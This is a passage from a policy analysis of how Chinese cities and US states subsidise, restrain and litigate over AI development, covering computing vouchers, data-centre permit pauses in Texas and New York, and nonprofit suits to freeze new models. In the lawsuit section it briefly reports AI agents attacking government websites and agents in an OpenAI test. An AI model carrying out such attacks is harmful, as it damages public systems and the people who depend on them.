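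The conditions on computing subsidies are mostly financial so far, although a city that pays half of a company's computing bill could also require safety tests. Shanghai's 2026 applicants must prove what they spent and must repay the subsidy if inspectors later find violations. Applicants for model or data vouchers also sign a pledge that their use won't endanger national security or public safety. The application pack contains no such pledge for computing vouchers, which go to the companies training models.

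In the same pack, the company lists the type and number of chips used for each training job, the size of the model, the amount of data, and the start and end times to the second. Officials can check these entries against the machines' original logs. California gets no comparable information under SB 53.

Shanghai uses the information to catch false claims, and only applicants provide it. The example on the form, a company renting 128 A800 chips for 90 days, suggests that the city expects modest projects. Running constantly at maximum speed, those chips would do about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the frontier threshold. But if the city wanted to monitor large training runs, it would already have a form and staff who know how to read the answers.

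Some subsidies reinforce China's national filing rules for chatbots. Shenzhen's model vouchers apply only to models that have completed the national filing. Longgang district's measures to support high-quality AI development offer 2 million yuan each to the first ten developers whose advanced models pass the filing. In effect, the district refunds part of developers' costs from a national requirement that slows them down. Shanghai had 137 filed models by the end of 2025, and the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported the number as a sign of progress.

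A little of the money goes to safety. Shanghai's 2025 measures will pay up to half the cost of platforms for AI companies, with a limit of 20 million yuan each, and safety governance is one of several purposes that qualify. The commission's measures on AI in manufacturing (2026) offer up to 10 million yuan for security tools for industrial models and agents. None of Shenzhen's 18 measures is specifically about safety, but its 2025 guide to funding for government AI lets the city consider security tests when it decides how much funding to give products used in government.

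Local regulators have also begun to give out subsidies. Shanghai's market regulator, which supervises the quality of AI products under the 2022 law, issued measures in September 2025 to support AI in advertising. The measures offer up to 12 million yuan for a project to develop AI agents for advertising, so the regulator could end up inspecting a product it helped fund.

### Other cities

Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, also subsidises computing. In July 2024 it increased its annual budget for computing vouchers and began subsidising interest on loans for large computing projects. The interest subsidy covers up to half of a company's interest, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year.

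Wenzhou, a smaller manufacturing city in the same province, introduced vouchers in August 2025. Under the Wenzhou government's *Policy Measures to Accelerate AI Innovation and Development (2025–2027)*, its districts generally refund up to 30% of the cost of domestically controlled computing power and up to 10% of the cost of other computing power. The limit is 500,000 yuan a year. At those rates, a company below the limit pays less for the domestic option unless that option costs at least 29% more before the refund for the same work. If Chinese chips are slower or harder to use, the subsidy speeds a company up by making computing less expensive, but it also encourages the company to use worse equipment.

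Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, opened an AI development bureau on 28 December 2025. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, reported that several other local governments had recently opened similar bureaus.

These are a few places in rich coastal provinces, so they can't show what all of China does. But they suggest that Shanghai and Shenzhen are typical of the cities where AI companies are likely to work. The two cities are unusual in having passed laws, though. Hangzhou and Wenzhou used government policy documents, which are easier to change.

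New restraints on AI research have come mainly from the central government. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a pilot programme for AI ethics review, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme starts in provinces and province-level cities that contain national pilot zones for AI, which should include both Shanghai and Guangdong, Shenzhen's province. If it works, companies in the two cities may get a working ethics review system from the central government, regardless of what happened to the committees their own laws promised in 2022.

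## Whether a Chinese locality could act as a brake

Shanghai and Shenzhen wrote a few restraints into their AI laws, but neither city appears to have published procedures for putting the main ones into practice. Could a city hold an AI company back when Beijing wanted the company to move faster? Scholars have argued for decades about how much freedom Chinese local governments have and how officials use it. Most of this research deals with economic reform, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

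### Competition between localities

Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995) argued in *Federalism, Chinese Style* that China's economy could grow so fast without secure property rights or independent courts because Beijing had given local governments a great deal of economic power and could no longer easily take it back. Localities approved foreign investments, set many prices and kept much of the revenue they collected. Under the tax contracts of 1988 to 1993, 19 of 35 provinces and large cities kept all the extra revenue they raised.

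Chinese localities compete for business. When a city heavily restricts its own companies, their costs rise and rivals elsewhere outsell them. Investment and workers then leave, and tax revenue falls. If Shenzhen made its AI developers wait six months before training a large model, they could move the work to Hangzhou, which also offers computing subsidies.

Competition between provinces has led a cautious one to drop its policy before. In 1989 Heilongjiang, a conservative province, tried to slow price rises on 383 goods. Guangdong had freed prices on the same goods, and they had fallen there at little cost to the government. Heilongjiang's policy was very expensive, and economists reported that the province had abandoned it.

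Localities have also defied Beijing. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Premier Li Peng tried to take back control of investment and finance. According to Montinola and colleagues, the governor of Guangdong refused to cooperate, many other governors followed him, and the attempt failed. Guangdong had money, allies and a popular policy, so Beijing would have had to give up a lot to overrule it.

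But Guangdong was resisting a central attempt to slow reform, and its governor was defending powers that made the province richer. A governor who slowed AI against Beijing's wishes would be giving up growth, so he would have less money to bargain with and probably fewer allies. China's central leaders were also divided in those years, and Deng Xiaoping used Guangdong's support in 1992 to turn policy back towards reform. A province may find it much harder to resist united leaders.

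The article also describes officials in Guangdong who didn't want promotion, because they had more autonomy and earned more where they were. If that were still common, the party's control over careers would matter less. But the evidence comes from the early 1990s, and Beijing could appoint and dismiss senior local officials even then. In 1994, Beijing also replaced the tax contracts with a system of national, local and shared taxes.

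### Who controls the careers and the experiments

The economist Chenggang Xu puts more weight on appointments. In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011), he describes a "regionally decentralized authoritarian" system, in which local governments run most of the economy while the central leadership controls local leaders' careers. Persson and Zhuravskaya describe a similar system, in which provincial party secretaries serve five-year terms and have strong reasons to pursue the goals Beijing announces. The party also moves local leaders around often, which gives them less time to build their own following.

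On Xu's account, a locality will slow AI if Beijing rewards it for doing so. If the party began to give mayors worse evaluations for AI accidents, cities might compete to prevent them as eagerly as they now compete for data centres. China could get strict local supervision fairly quickly this way, but it would probably disappear once Beijing changed what it rewarded.

In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) describes localities as having more room to start new policies. He studied how China reorganised its state-owned companies after 1978, despite opposition from powerful interests. Local governments tried out new policies, and Beijing kept the final say. A successful trial could spread to the rest of the country, which Chinese officials call moving "from point to surface".

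Under Xi Jinping, the order of steps seems to have changed somewhat. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, find that local governments now get permission to act from a central document on a reform. They then write policies in the direction Beijing has set and report back on how those policies worked. Shenzhen's AI law fits this description well, because Beijing had told the city to explore the field in a central plan issued two years earlier.

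Not everyone accepts that Beijing directed the earlier experiments. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* presents historical evidence that many important reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials. It links these bottom-up reforms to faster productivity growth, and top-down reforms to faster capital accumulation. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) describes a debate about the present, in which some scholars point to the political risk that local officials now face when they experiment, while others think the regime needs local experiments to survive.

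Suppose Shenzhen required an outside safety test before any company there trained a model above a certain size. If the theory of local competition is right, developers would leave and the city would drop the rule. Xu's account suggests that the city's leaders would propose the rule only if they expected their superiors to like it. Heilmann's account leaves the most room for such a rule, because Beijing might let a trial run while it decided its own position on safety tests. But the rule would last only as long as Beijing tolerated it.

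### What gets local leaders promoted

These accounts depend partly on what officials think will help their careers. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, compared the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 with economic performance in their provinces. Leaders whose provinces did better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's time in office mattered more than performance in any one year.

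This gives a mayor a reason to favour AI companies, but a weaker reason to avoid a single delay. Suppose holding back one company cut a city's growth by half a percentage point for a year, which would be a very large effect. Average growth over a five-year term would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. If Li and Zhou are right, the growth incentive should discourage broad restrictions on the industry much more than a few months' delay to one model.

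In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no evidence that strong growth earned officials a higher party rank at any party congress since the reforms began. They collected biographies of members of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the party draws its top leaders, and analyzed them with a statistical method designed for rankings that outsiders can only partly observe. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected all mattered for rank.

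If connections decide careers, a mayor with a powerful patron could slow an AI company and keep the job, as long as the patron didn't object. This independence is weak, because the patron can withdraw protection at any time. Given the finding about revenue, mayors also have a reason to please successful companies, which pay taxes.

Li Qiang's career fits this account quite well. He was Shanghai's party secretary in 2022, when the city passed its AI law and a long lockdown shrank its economy. He became China's premier in March 2023. Li had worked closely with Xi in Zhejiang in the 2000s. But Beijing wanted strict lockdowns, so his promotion may also have rewarded him for carrying out a central policy despite the great harm to Shanghai. If so, a mayor thinking of defying Beijing over AI would have even more reason not to.

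The evidence on cities is mostly similar. In *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, Landry studied the mayors of all prefecture-level cities, the tier below provinces, from 1990 to 2000. He found that a city's economic performance had little effect on whether its mayor was promoted or lost office. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) found no link between growth and promotion in the data on prefecture leaders he had collected for his dissertation.

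| | Officials | Did growth help their careers? | What it implies for a mayor who slows an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Top provincial leaders, 1979–1995 | Yes, especially average growth over a term | A broad slowdown is costly, but one short delay is not |
| Shih and colleagues | Central Committee members since the reforms began | No evidence that it did | Connections and tax revenue matter more |
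| Landry | Mayors, 1990–2000 | Very little | Lost growth is unlikely to end a career |
| Wiebe | Prefecture leaders | No | Lost growth is unlikely to end a career |

The studies may conflict partly because Li and Zhou followed leaders into and out of particular jobs, while Shih and his colleagues measured rank within the party. Growth and connections can also both matter, if growth mainly helps officials who already have connections. Some research on city leaders since 2000 finds that growth improves their chances of promotion, so the question isn't settled.

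None of the four studies measured what happens to an official who obstructs a technology that the leadership has publicly backed. Disobedience probably affects promotion even if growth doesn't. Landry found that the party could still enforce key rules on local officials even as it gave cities more economic power. A mayor could therefore risk much more by ignoring an instruction than by letting growth slow.

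### Cases where cities restrain technology companies

Chinese cities do restrain technology companies when a product uses their streets. Under December 2023 guidance from the Ministry of Transport, a fully driverless taxi may operate with just a remote safety officer only if the city government agrees, and only in designated areas. Each officer may watch no more than three cars. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on connected vehicles also confines driverless cars to areas and roads that its traffic police choose.

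This power is real, but it depends partly on Beijing. The ministry's guidance lets cities decide, so a city that withholds consent is using an option Beijing gave it. Shenzhen acted under its special power to legislate, although Beijing had asked it in a 2020 plan to explore self-driving vehicles. Shenzhen's rule also made driverless cars legal on some roads, so it sped up their use in some ways and slowed it in others.

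Cities also face local pressure to slow AI down. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city to limit Baidu's driverless taxis, which were competing with its drivers. Baidu kept running the service. The request suggests that local support for a brake might come from people who lose work to AI, since they can complain to their city's government.

Ride-hailing is a stronger precedent. National ministries legalised it in 2016 and left many of the conditions to cities. Beijing and Shanghai then required drivers to have local household registration, which most migrant workers lack. Didi, the largest company, said that fewer than 3% of its Shanghai drivers qualified. The two cities' rules were much stricter than the national one, even though the central government was promoting internet businesses at the time. But the national rule allowed cities to do this, and many drivers kept working without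 permits.

A city has less power over a general-purpose model than over a driverless taxi. It can keep the taxi off its streets, whereas a developer can train a model in another province and offer it online to residents even if the city objects. Local officials could stop their own departments from using the model, but they would have trouble keeping it from residents.

Chatbot filings give province-level officials a better chance to delay a model. Companies file their services with the provincial office of the national internet regulator, so that office could ask for more tests or leave an application unprocessed. In the early 1990s, local branches of China's state banks answered to both the banking system and the local government, and Montinola and colleagues found that the local government came to have more influence over them as reform went on. If provincial internet offices work the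 same way, a governor who disliked a product might be able to slow its approval without announcing a policy.

The early waits for approval don't show that any locality deliberately slowed AI down, because regulators were still learning to apply a new national rule. To find deliberate delay, a researcher would have to compare waiting times for similar services in different provinces. Even then, a long wait in one province might be due to a shortage of staff or an unpublished central instruction. Local governments in Shanghai and Shenzhen seem more eager to reward filings than to delay them.

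Local safety bodies have less power to stop a model than the filing offices do. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which began work in 2024 with support from the city, does research and tests models but doesn't license them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy. The framework sets "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. A developer that follows the framework should suspend the development or release of a model that crosses a red line.

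The laboratory tested recent models against its framework and concluded that none had crossed a red line. The framework covers the same kinds of danger as the American state laws, and its call to suspend development goes further than anything in SB 53. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory is a research institute that also develops models. Shanghai could turn the framework into a brake by refusing computing vouchers to companies that don't follow it. The city's current subsidy rules don't appear to include such a condition.

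### When Beijing holds the localities back

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local governments kept proposing the same new projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). He was speaking at a two-day conference on cities. All seven members of the party's top committee attended, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping heralds new urban growth model at Central Urban Work Conference* (2025). The *People's Daily* put his words on its front page.

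The rebuke was unusually blunt for state media. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) connected it to falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad. When many provinces build the same kind of factory, they produce more than they can sell and undercut one another. The rebuke had nothing to do with dangerous models.

Local officials could fairly reply that they were doing what Beijing had asked. Analysts cited by Chinascope said the central government's call had prompted the investment. Earlier in 2025, according to a translation by CSET, Xi had told the Politburo that policy support for AI was very important and called for overall planning of computing infrastructure. So Beijing wanted a lot of AI investment but also wanted to decide where it went.

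China had the same problem long before AI. In 1992 almost every province had its own car assembly plant, and the country's more than 126 plants made an average of about 10,000 vehicles each. The number of development zones for attracting investors grew from 117 in 1991 to an estimated 2,700 a year later. Montinola and colleagues blamed local trade barriers for keeping the small car plants in business. If local officials pursue AI for similar reasons, a speech by Xi may not be enough to stop them.

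Reuters reported in July 2025 that China's state planning agency had already tightened the conditions for new data centres and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Many existing centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. The following month, an official from the agency said Beijing would discourage provinces from copying each other in AI.

These measures slow some local projects, but they could speed up the development of the most powerful models, because spreading chips across provinces is a poor way to train one very large model. Suppose ten cities each bought 5,000 A800 chips, the type in Shanghai's sample subsidy application. Running nonstop at maximum speed, one city's chips would take about two years to reach the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. If Beijing put all 50,000 chips in one place, they would take about 74 days. Real training is slower,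 and the chips would also need very fast connections.

Local enthusiasm for AI can therefore accidentally slow frontier AI development by tying up chips and electricity in data centres that few companies use. Nobody could rely on this as a safety measure. It is also the opposite of the role that defenders of American federalism give the states, since in this dispute the provinces wanted to build faster and Beijing told them to stop.

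### Power, independence and will

Chinese localities have more practical power over AI companies than the restraining articles in their laws suggest. A data centre needs land, electricity and a grid connection, and a city can delay all three. It can also withhold subsidies or send inspectors. A few months' delay to a large computing project could cost a developer more than the maximum fine under SB 53. Localities have less power once a model exists, because another locality can host the model and the national regulator oversees its release.

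Chinese localities have much less independence than US states. Guangdong's success after 1989 shows that provinces can sometimes resist Beijing, but it depended on a divided central leadership and on policies that paid for themselves. Studies disagree about whether economic growth helps officials get promoted, but even in those that find growth unimportant, the party controls promotions. Beijing can't monitor everything, so a city may delay a project for a while, but this becomes much riskier once a ministry asks why the project is late.

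Localities have more reason to slow AI when they bear the harm themselves. Driverless taxis threaten local jobs and can block local roads, so a mayor has reason to restrict them. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers the whole country, but the city that delays it loses the investment. American states have the same problem, as supporters of a national rule point out. But New York voters who worry about a catastrophe can elect a governor who promises to act, while Shanghai residents have no comparable way to make their leaders respond.

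A Chinese locality could probably slow a particular AI project that harmed its own residents, if Beijing had left the decision to local officials or wasn't paying much attention. It is much less likely to slow frontier development for the sake of safety when Beijing has asked for speed. The available cases support the first claim better than the second, because none of them involved a city in open conflict with a central government that wanted a particular model released.

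### What would show that a locality can hold out

A convincing case of a locality slowing AI down would start with a clear central instruction to go faster, such as a ministry telling Shanghai to approve a computing centre or let a developer proceed. The city would then have to refuse or delay on its own initiative and give a reason that no other central agency had supplied. Otherwise the dispute might be between two ministries, with Shanghai acting for one of them.

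The refusal would also have to last after Beijing objected. Suppose Shanghai finally wrote its procedures for high-risk products, put general-purpose models on the list, and blocked the release of one that failed a safety test. If the State Council told the city to allow the release and the model was still on hold six months later, Shanghai would have shown that it could impose a delay Beijing didn't want. The evidence would be stronger if the city's leaders kept their posts at the next round of appointments, and if other cities copied the rule.

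Such a case may never become public, because Chinese officials usually settle disagreements in private. Approval records would be a more practical test. If Beijing ordered all provincial offices to shorten their reviews of chatbots, researchers could check whether some provinces still took longer than others with similar staff and applications. If the gap lasted for years in provinces whose leaders had publicly raised safety concerns, that would suggest local officials can resist pressure for speed. If it closed within weeks of the order, that would suggest they had been slow only while Beijing allowed it.

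## How US states speed AI up and slow it through land, power and courts

A Chinese city that wanted to delay an AI company would probably do it through land or electricity. American states control both too, and several used that control in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. States also subsidize AI development through tax breaks, and their courts can order a company to stop what it is doing.

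### What the Texas tax exemption is worth

More than thirty states exempt data centres from some or all of their sales tax. Several don't publish the cost, so there is no reliable national total. Texas matters most for AI. It is second to Virginia in working data centres and has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

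Texas normally charges a 6.25% state sales tax. It exempts a large data centre's servers, cooling equipment and electricity for at least ten years if the owner invests $200 million or more and creates at least 20 jobs. Bigger projects can keep the exemption for up to 20 years. Local sales taxes still apply.

A developer that spends $10 billion on servers therefore saves $625 million, enough to buy 6.25% more servers. It saves again if it replaces them after five years. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* puts the cost to the state at more than $1 billion a year, and perhaps $3.2 billion over the next two years. The two-year figure implies about $26 billion of untaxed purchases a year.

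Shenzhen caps its computing vouchers at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), so the developer in the example would gain more than 400 times as much from the Texas exemption. Unlike the vouchers, the exemption favours the companies that buy the most equipment, including those that train frontier models.

A tax exemption wouldn't speed AI up if it only persuaded a company to build in Texas instead of Oklahoma. But when most states offer one, no state gains much of an advantage and developers pay less almost everywhere.

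Cities give tax breaks too. Oracle says its AI campus in Abilene will provide 1,000 long-term jobs and pay the city about $30 million a year even after a local tax abatement (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). But the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100.

Support for these exemptions is weakening. Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor of Texas, has called for an end to his state's, and Governor Hochul wants to repeal New York's for large data centres.

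### Public computers and relaxed rules

New York and California also want to supply computing power themselves. In 2024 New York committed up to $275 million to Empire AI, which gives researchers at the state's universities a shared supercomputer. The supercomputer speeds up academic research, including some on safety, but is far too small to compete with the leading developers' systems.

California's version, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53 created a group to design a public computing cluster for people who can't afford their own computing power. The group must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the state budget funds its work. The law also puts duties on large developers.

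Texas and Utah run regulatory sandboxes, which offer companies relief from state rules. Texas created its sandbox in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. There, a company can test a product for up to 36 months without some of the licences it would otherwise need, but must report on the results. The law's own bans still apply, including one on developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves.

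Utah has negotiated agreements of this kind since 2024. In January 2026 it announced one that lets Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

Sandboxes speed up the use of AI in regulated professions much more than they speed up frontier development. Neither state requires a licence to train a large model, so developers need no exemption at that stage.

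### The pause in Texas

Governor Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. On 3 August 2026 he told regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the state's grid before letting any of them go ahead (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The total was more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand.

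The pause was much narrower than the announcement suggested. It mainly affected about 300 projects of at least 75 megawatts, which ERCOT planned to study together in a group called Batch Zero. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains that many others could carry on:

- data centres that rely on their own power plants, such as one that Chevron plans to supply for Microsoft
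- more than 150 projects of 25 to 75 megawatts, which ERCOT said it had no authority to stop and which only had to answer a survey
- projects under 25 megawatts, which didn't have to answer it

About 50 counties also lie outside ERCOT's region, as National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) points out.

Even the 300 large projects may have lost little time. ERCOT already had to check whether they were ready to build, and the order moved that check to an earlier stage. ERCOT asked to extend several deadlines, but kept 9 April 2027 as the date for telling developers how much power they could have. The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was "not a moratorium". Beth Garza, a former independent monitor of ERCOT's market, doubted that ERCOT would meet the April date,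 though she thought the original schedule might have been unrealistic anyway.

In September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported. The halt could affect projects with their own gas plants, which need air pollution permits. Two advocacy groups soon noticed that the agency was still issuing some construction permits. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

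The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter and before ERCOT had published its audit. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that SpaceX then received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre project. Within days the state had approved about 5 gigawatts of new gas power for data centres, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Texas data centres now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of their own gas power.

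By 3 December, 95% of projects had responded to the grid audit, and ERCOT planned to finish it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

A longer pause may follow when Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January. She has promised to block all data centre approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) notes that how long this lasts will depend on lawmakers and on her legal powers. She has said she can't stop projects that already have their permits. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of on-site power before she takes over, so her promise may be giving developers a reason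 to hurry.

A majority of the state Senate backs a bill on data centres' cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax abatements, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The bill's rules would start in September 2027. Hinojosa's proposed pause on new permits might last only months if she ends it as soon as a bill like that becomes law.

### New York and local moratoria

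New York acted three weeks before Texas. On 14 July, Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) says the order exempts data centres used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Empire AI could therefore still expand.

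| | Texas grid pause | Texas permit pause | New York moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| What stopped | Approval to join ERCOT's grid | Air and other environmental permits | State permits with incomplete applications |
| Main projects affected | About 300 of 75 megawatts or more | Data centres under audit | 50 megawatts or more |
| Position in early December | Audit nearly finished; study results due 9 April 2027 | Over since 16 November | In force until the state finalises its standards |

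Hochul's office said her pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June, covering data centres above 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not received it when she issued her order. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

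By July, more than 100 local governments had adopted or considered a moratorium on data centres. That count includes proposals as well as enacted bans, so it is a poor measure of how much construction has stopped. The most important local case may be Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD.

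### How much computing power the pauses delayed

No sound estimate exists. The 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue would be a very poor estimate because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build only once. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that much of the load "will not actually come here".

If all 5 gigawatts that Texas approved in the first days after the permit pause had been waiting for the full eight weeks, the delay would be roughly equal to losing 0.8 gigawatts for a year. This estimate leaves out projects that were still waiting after those first days. For comparison, six buildings at the Abilene campus use about 0.6 gigawatts, by Epoch AI's conversion.

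The real loss was probably much smaller. Almost 1.9 of the 5 gigawatts belong to an expansion of the gas plant for an OpenAI campus, where construction was already well under way in October. A permit that arrives eight weeks late doesn't delay the campus if the buildings the plant will power aren't ready. Epoch also estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene came online around 1 November, while both Texas pauses were in force.

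The grid pause could eventually cause more delay. Walton (2026) reported in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, a Houston utility, expected 14 gigawatts of its customers' projects to qualify for Batch Zero. The pause may have delayed those projects very little if ERCOT publishes its April results on time, but if the results come three months late, projects otherwise ready to connect could lose up to three months each.

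In May, large electricity users seeking more than 12 gigawatts in total were waiting to connect to New York's grid, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). That figure includes factories and other users as well as data centres, and nobody has shown how many of the data centres would have started construction within the year.

### Whether developers move elsewhere

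Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment to other states. Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer at HSF Kramer, said any state that stands in the way will "be left behind" (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation’s First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Both have an interest in discouraging moratoria, and neither named a project that had left.

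Developers could plausibly move, though, because they can serve New York from another state and lose little by building there if they can find power. The duplicate applications in the Texas queue also suggest that developers keep several sites in reserve.

In Texas, the clearest response to a grid pause has been to generate power off the grid. A company with its own gas turbines doesn't need ERCOT's approval and can keep its land and staff in the state, but it pays for the plant and adds to local pollution.

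Developers find it harder to move elsewhere when several important places pause new projects at once. If Texas, Loudoun County and New York all refused new projects for a year, developers would compete for fewer sites with spare electricity. Elon Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by writing that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative.

### The suit against five AI companies

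Public Citizen filed its San Francisco suit on 12 November with three other non-profits: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that people could keep using the current versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

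The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also used against OpenAI four days later. They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. They cite attacks by AI agents on government websites and warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could destroy humanity.

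Meta declined to comment on the day of the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. An OpenAI spokesperson raised one possible defence in response to an earlier suit by Florida, saying AI policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That objection is weaker against a suit that names five of the largest developers.

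The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count, so the groups will need evidence of other costs.

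Proving the danger will be harder. The cyberattacks happened, but the plaintiffs want the court to stop work on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate is alarming, but it isn't an admission that Anthropic's next model will hurt anyone. A judge could easily conclude that the attacks justify an order about secure testing but not a halt to all development.

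The companies can also argue that California has already chosen not to ban dangerous releases, since its governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained such a ban, and SB 53 left it out. Judges sometimes refuse relief under the Unfair Competition Law when granting it would require them to set complex economic policy. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 leaves other duties in place, and that a legislature's failure to ban something doesn't make it lawful.

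The court would also have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers change their systems constantly, and some changes make the systems safer. A computing threshold like the one in SB 53 would be easier to apply, but a company could still improve a model it had already trained. SpaceX is based in Texas and might contest a California court's power over its Texas work. Developers that aren't part of the suit could keep working, and their models might catch up with those of the five companies.

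Even a successful case might take years. California counties sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, partly on the theory that the paint was a public nuisance, and settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the plaintiffs would have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order.

A narrower order seems more realistic. In September, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge has not yet ruled. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that it is aligned with human values. That condition might amount to a ban, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI is aligned.

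### How liability could slow AI without a new statute

Courts can also slow developers down without ordering them to stop. Under state negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm it causes. Judges built most of this law case by case, so they can apply it to AI before any legislature acts.

Suppose a month of extra tests would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales. The tests would cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 2% to 1%, preventing $100 million of damage on average. The developer should delay the release if it expects to pay for the damage, but would be $50 million better off releasing immediately if it expects to escape payment.

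In theory, liability can therefore delay dangerous models without delaying safe ones. It could also apply to companies below the revenue thresholds in the state frontier laws. An insurer might ask for the same tests before covering a developer.

In practice a victim has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which can be hard when other people have used or modified the model. Product liability would spare some victims from proving carelessness, but judges have only begun to decide whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a teenager's death. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

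Congress could weaken this pressure. In its March framework, the White House would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but it opposes penalising developers for what other people do with their models, AP reported. A ban on such penalties could protect a developer when a criminal used its chatbot to plan an attack. It would help OpenAI less in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test.

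### Limits on power and limits on models

A safety law applies to AI based on what a model might do. New York's RAISE Act, for example, makes a developer explain how it assesses catastrophic risk. The state's data centre order would apply regardless of that risk. It would delay a site for streaming films as much as one for training a dangerous model, but exempt a research centre that trained the same model.

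Grid and zoning decisions also take effect slowly. A project that loses its place this year might not have supplied computing power until 2028, and developers continue to train models in existing data centres. A company that runs short of power might serve fewer customers to protect its largest training run, in which case the shortage would slow the use of AI before it slowed frontier development.

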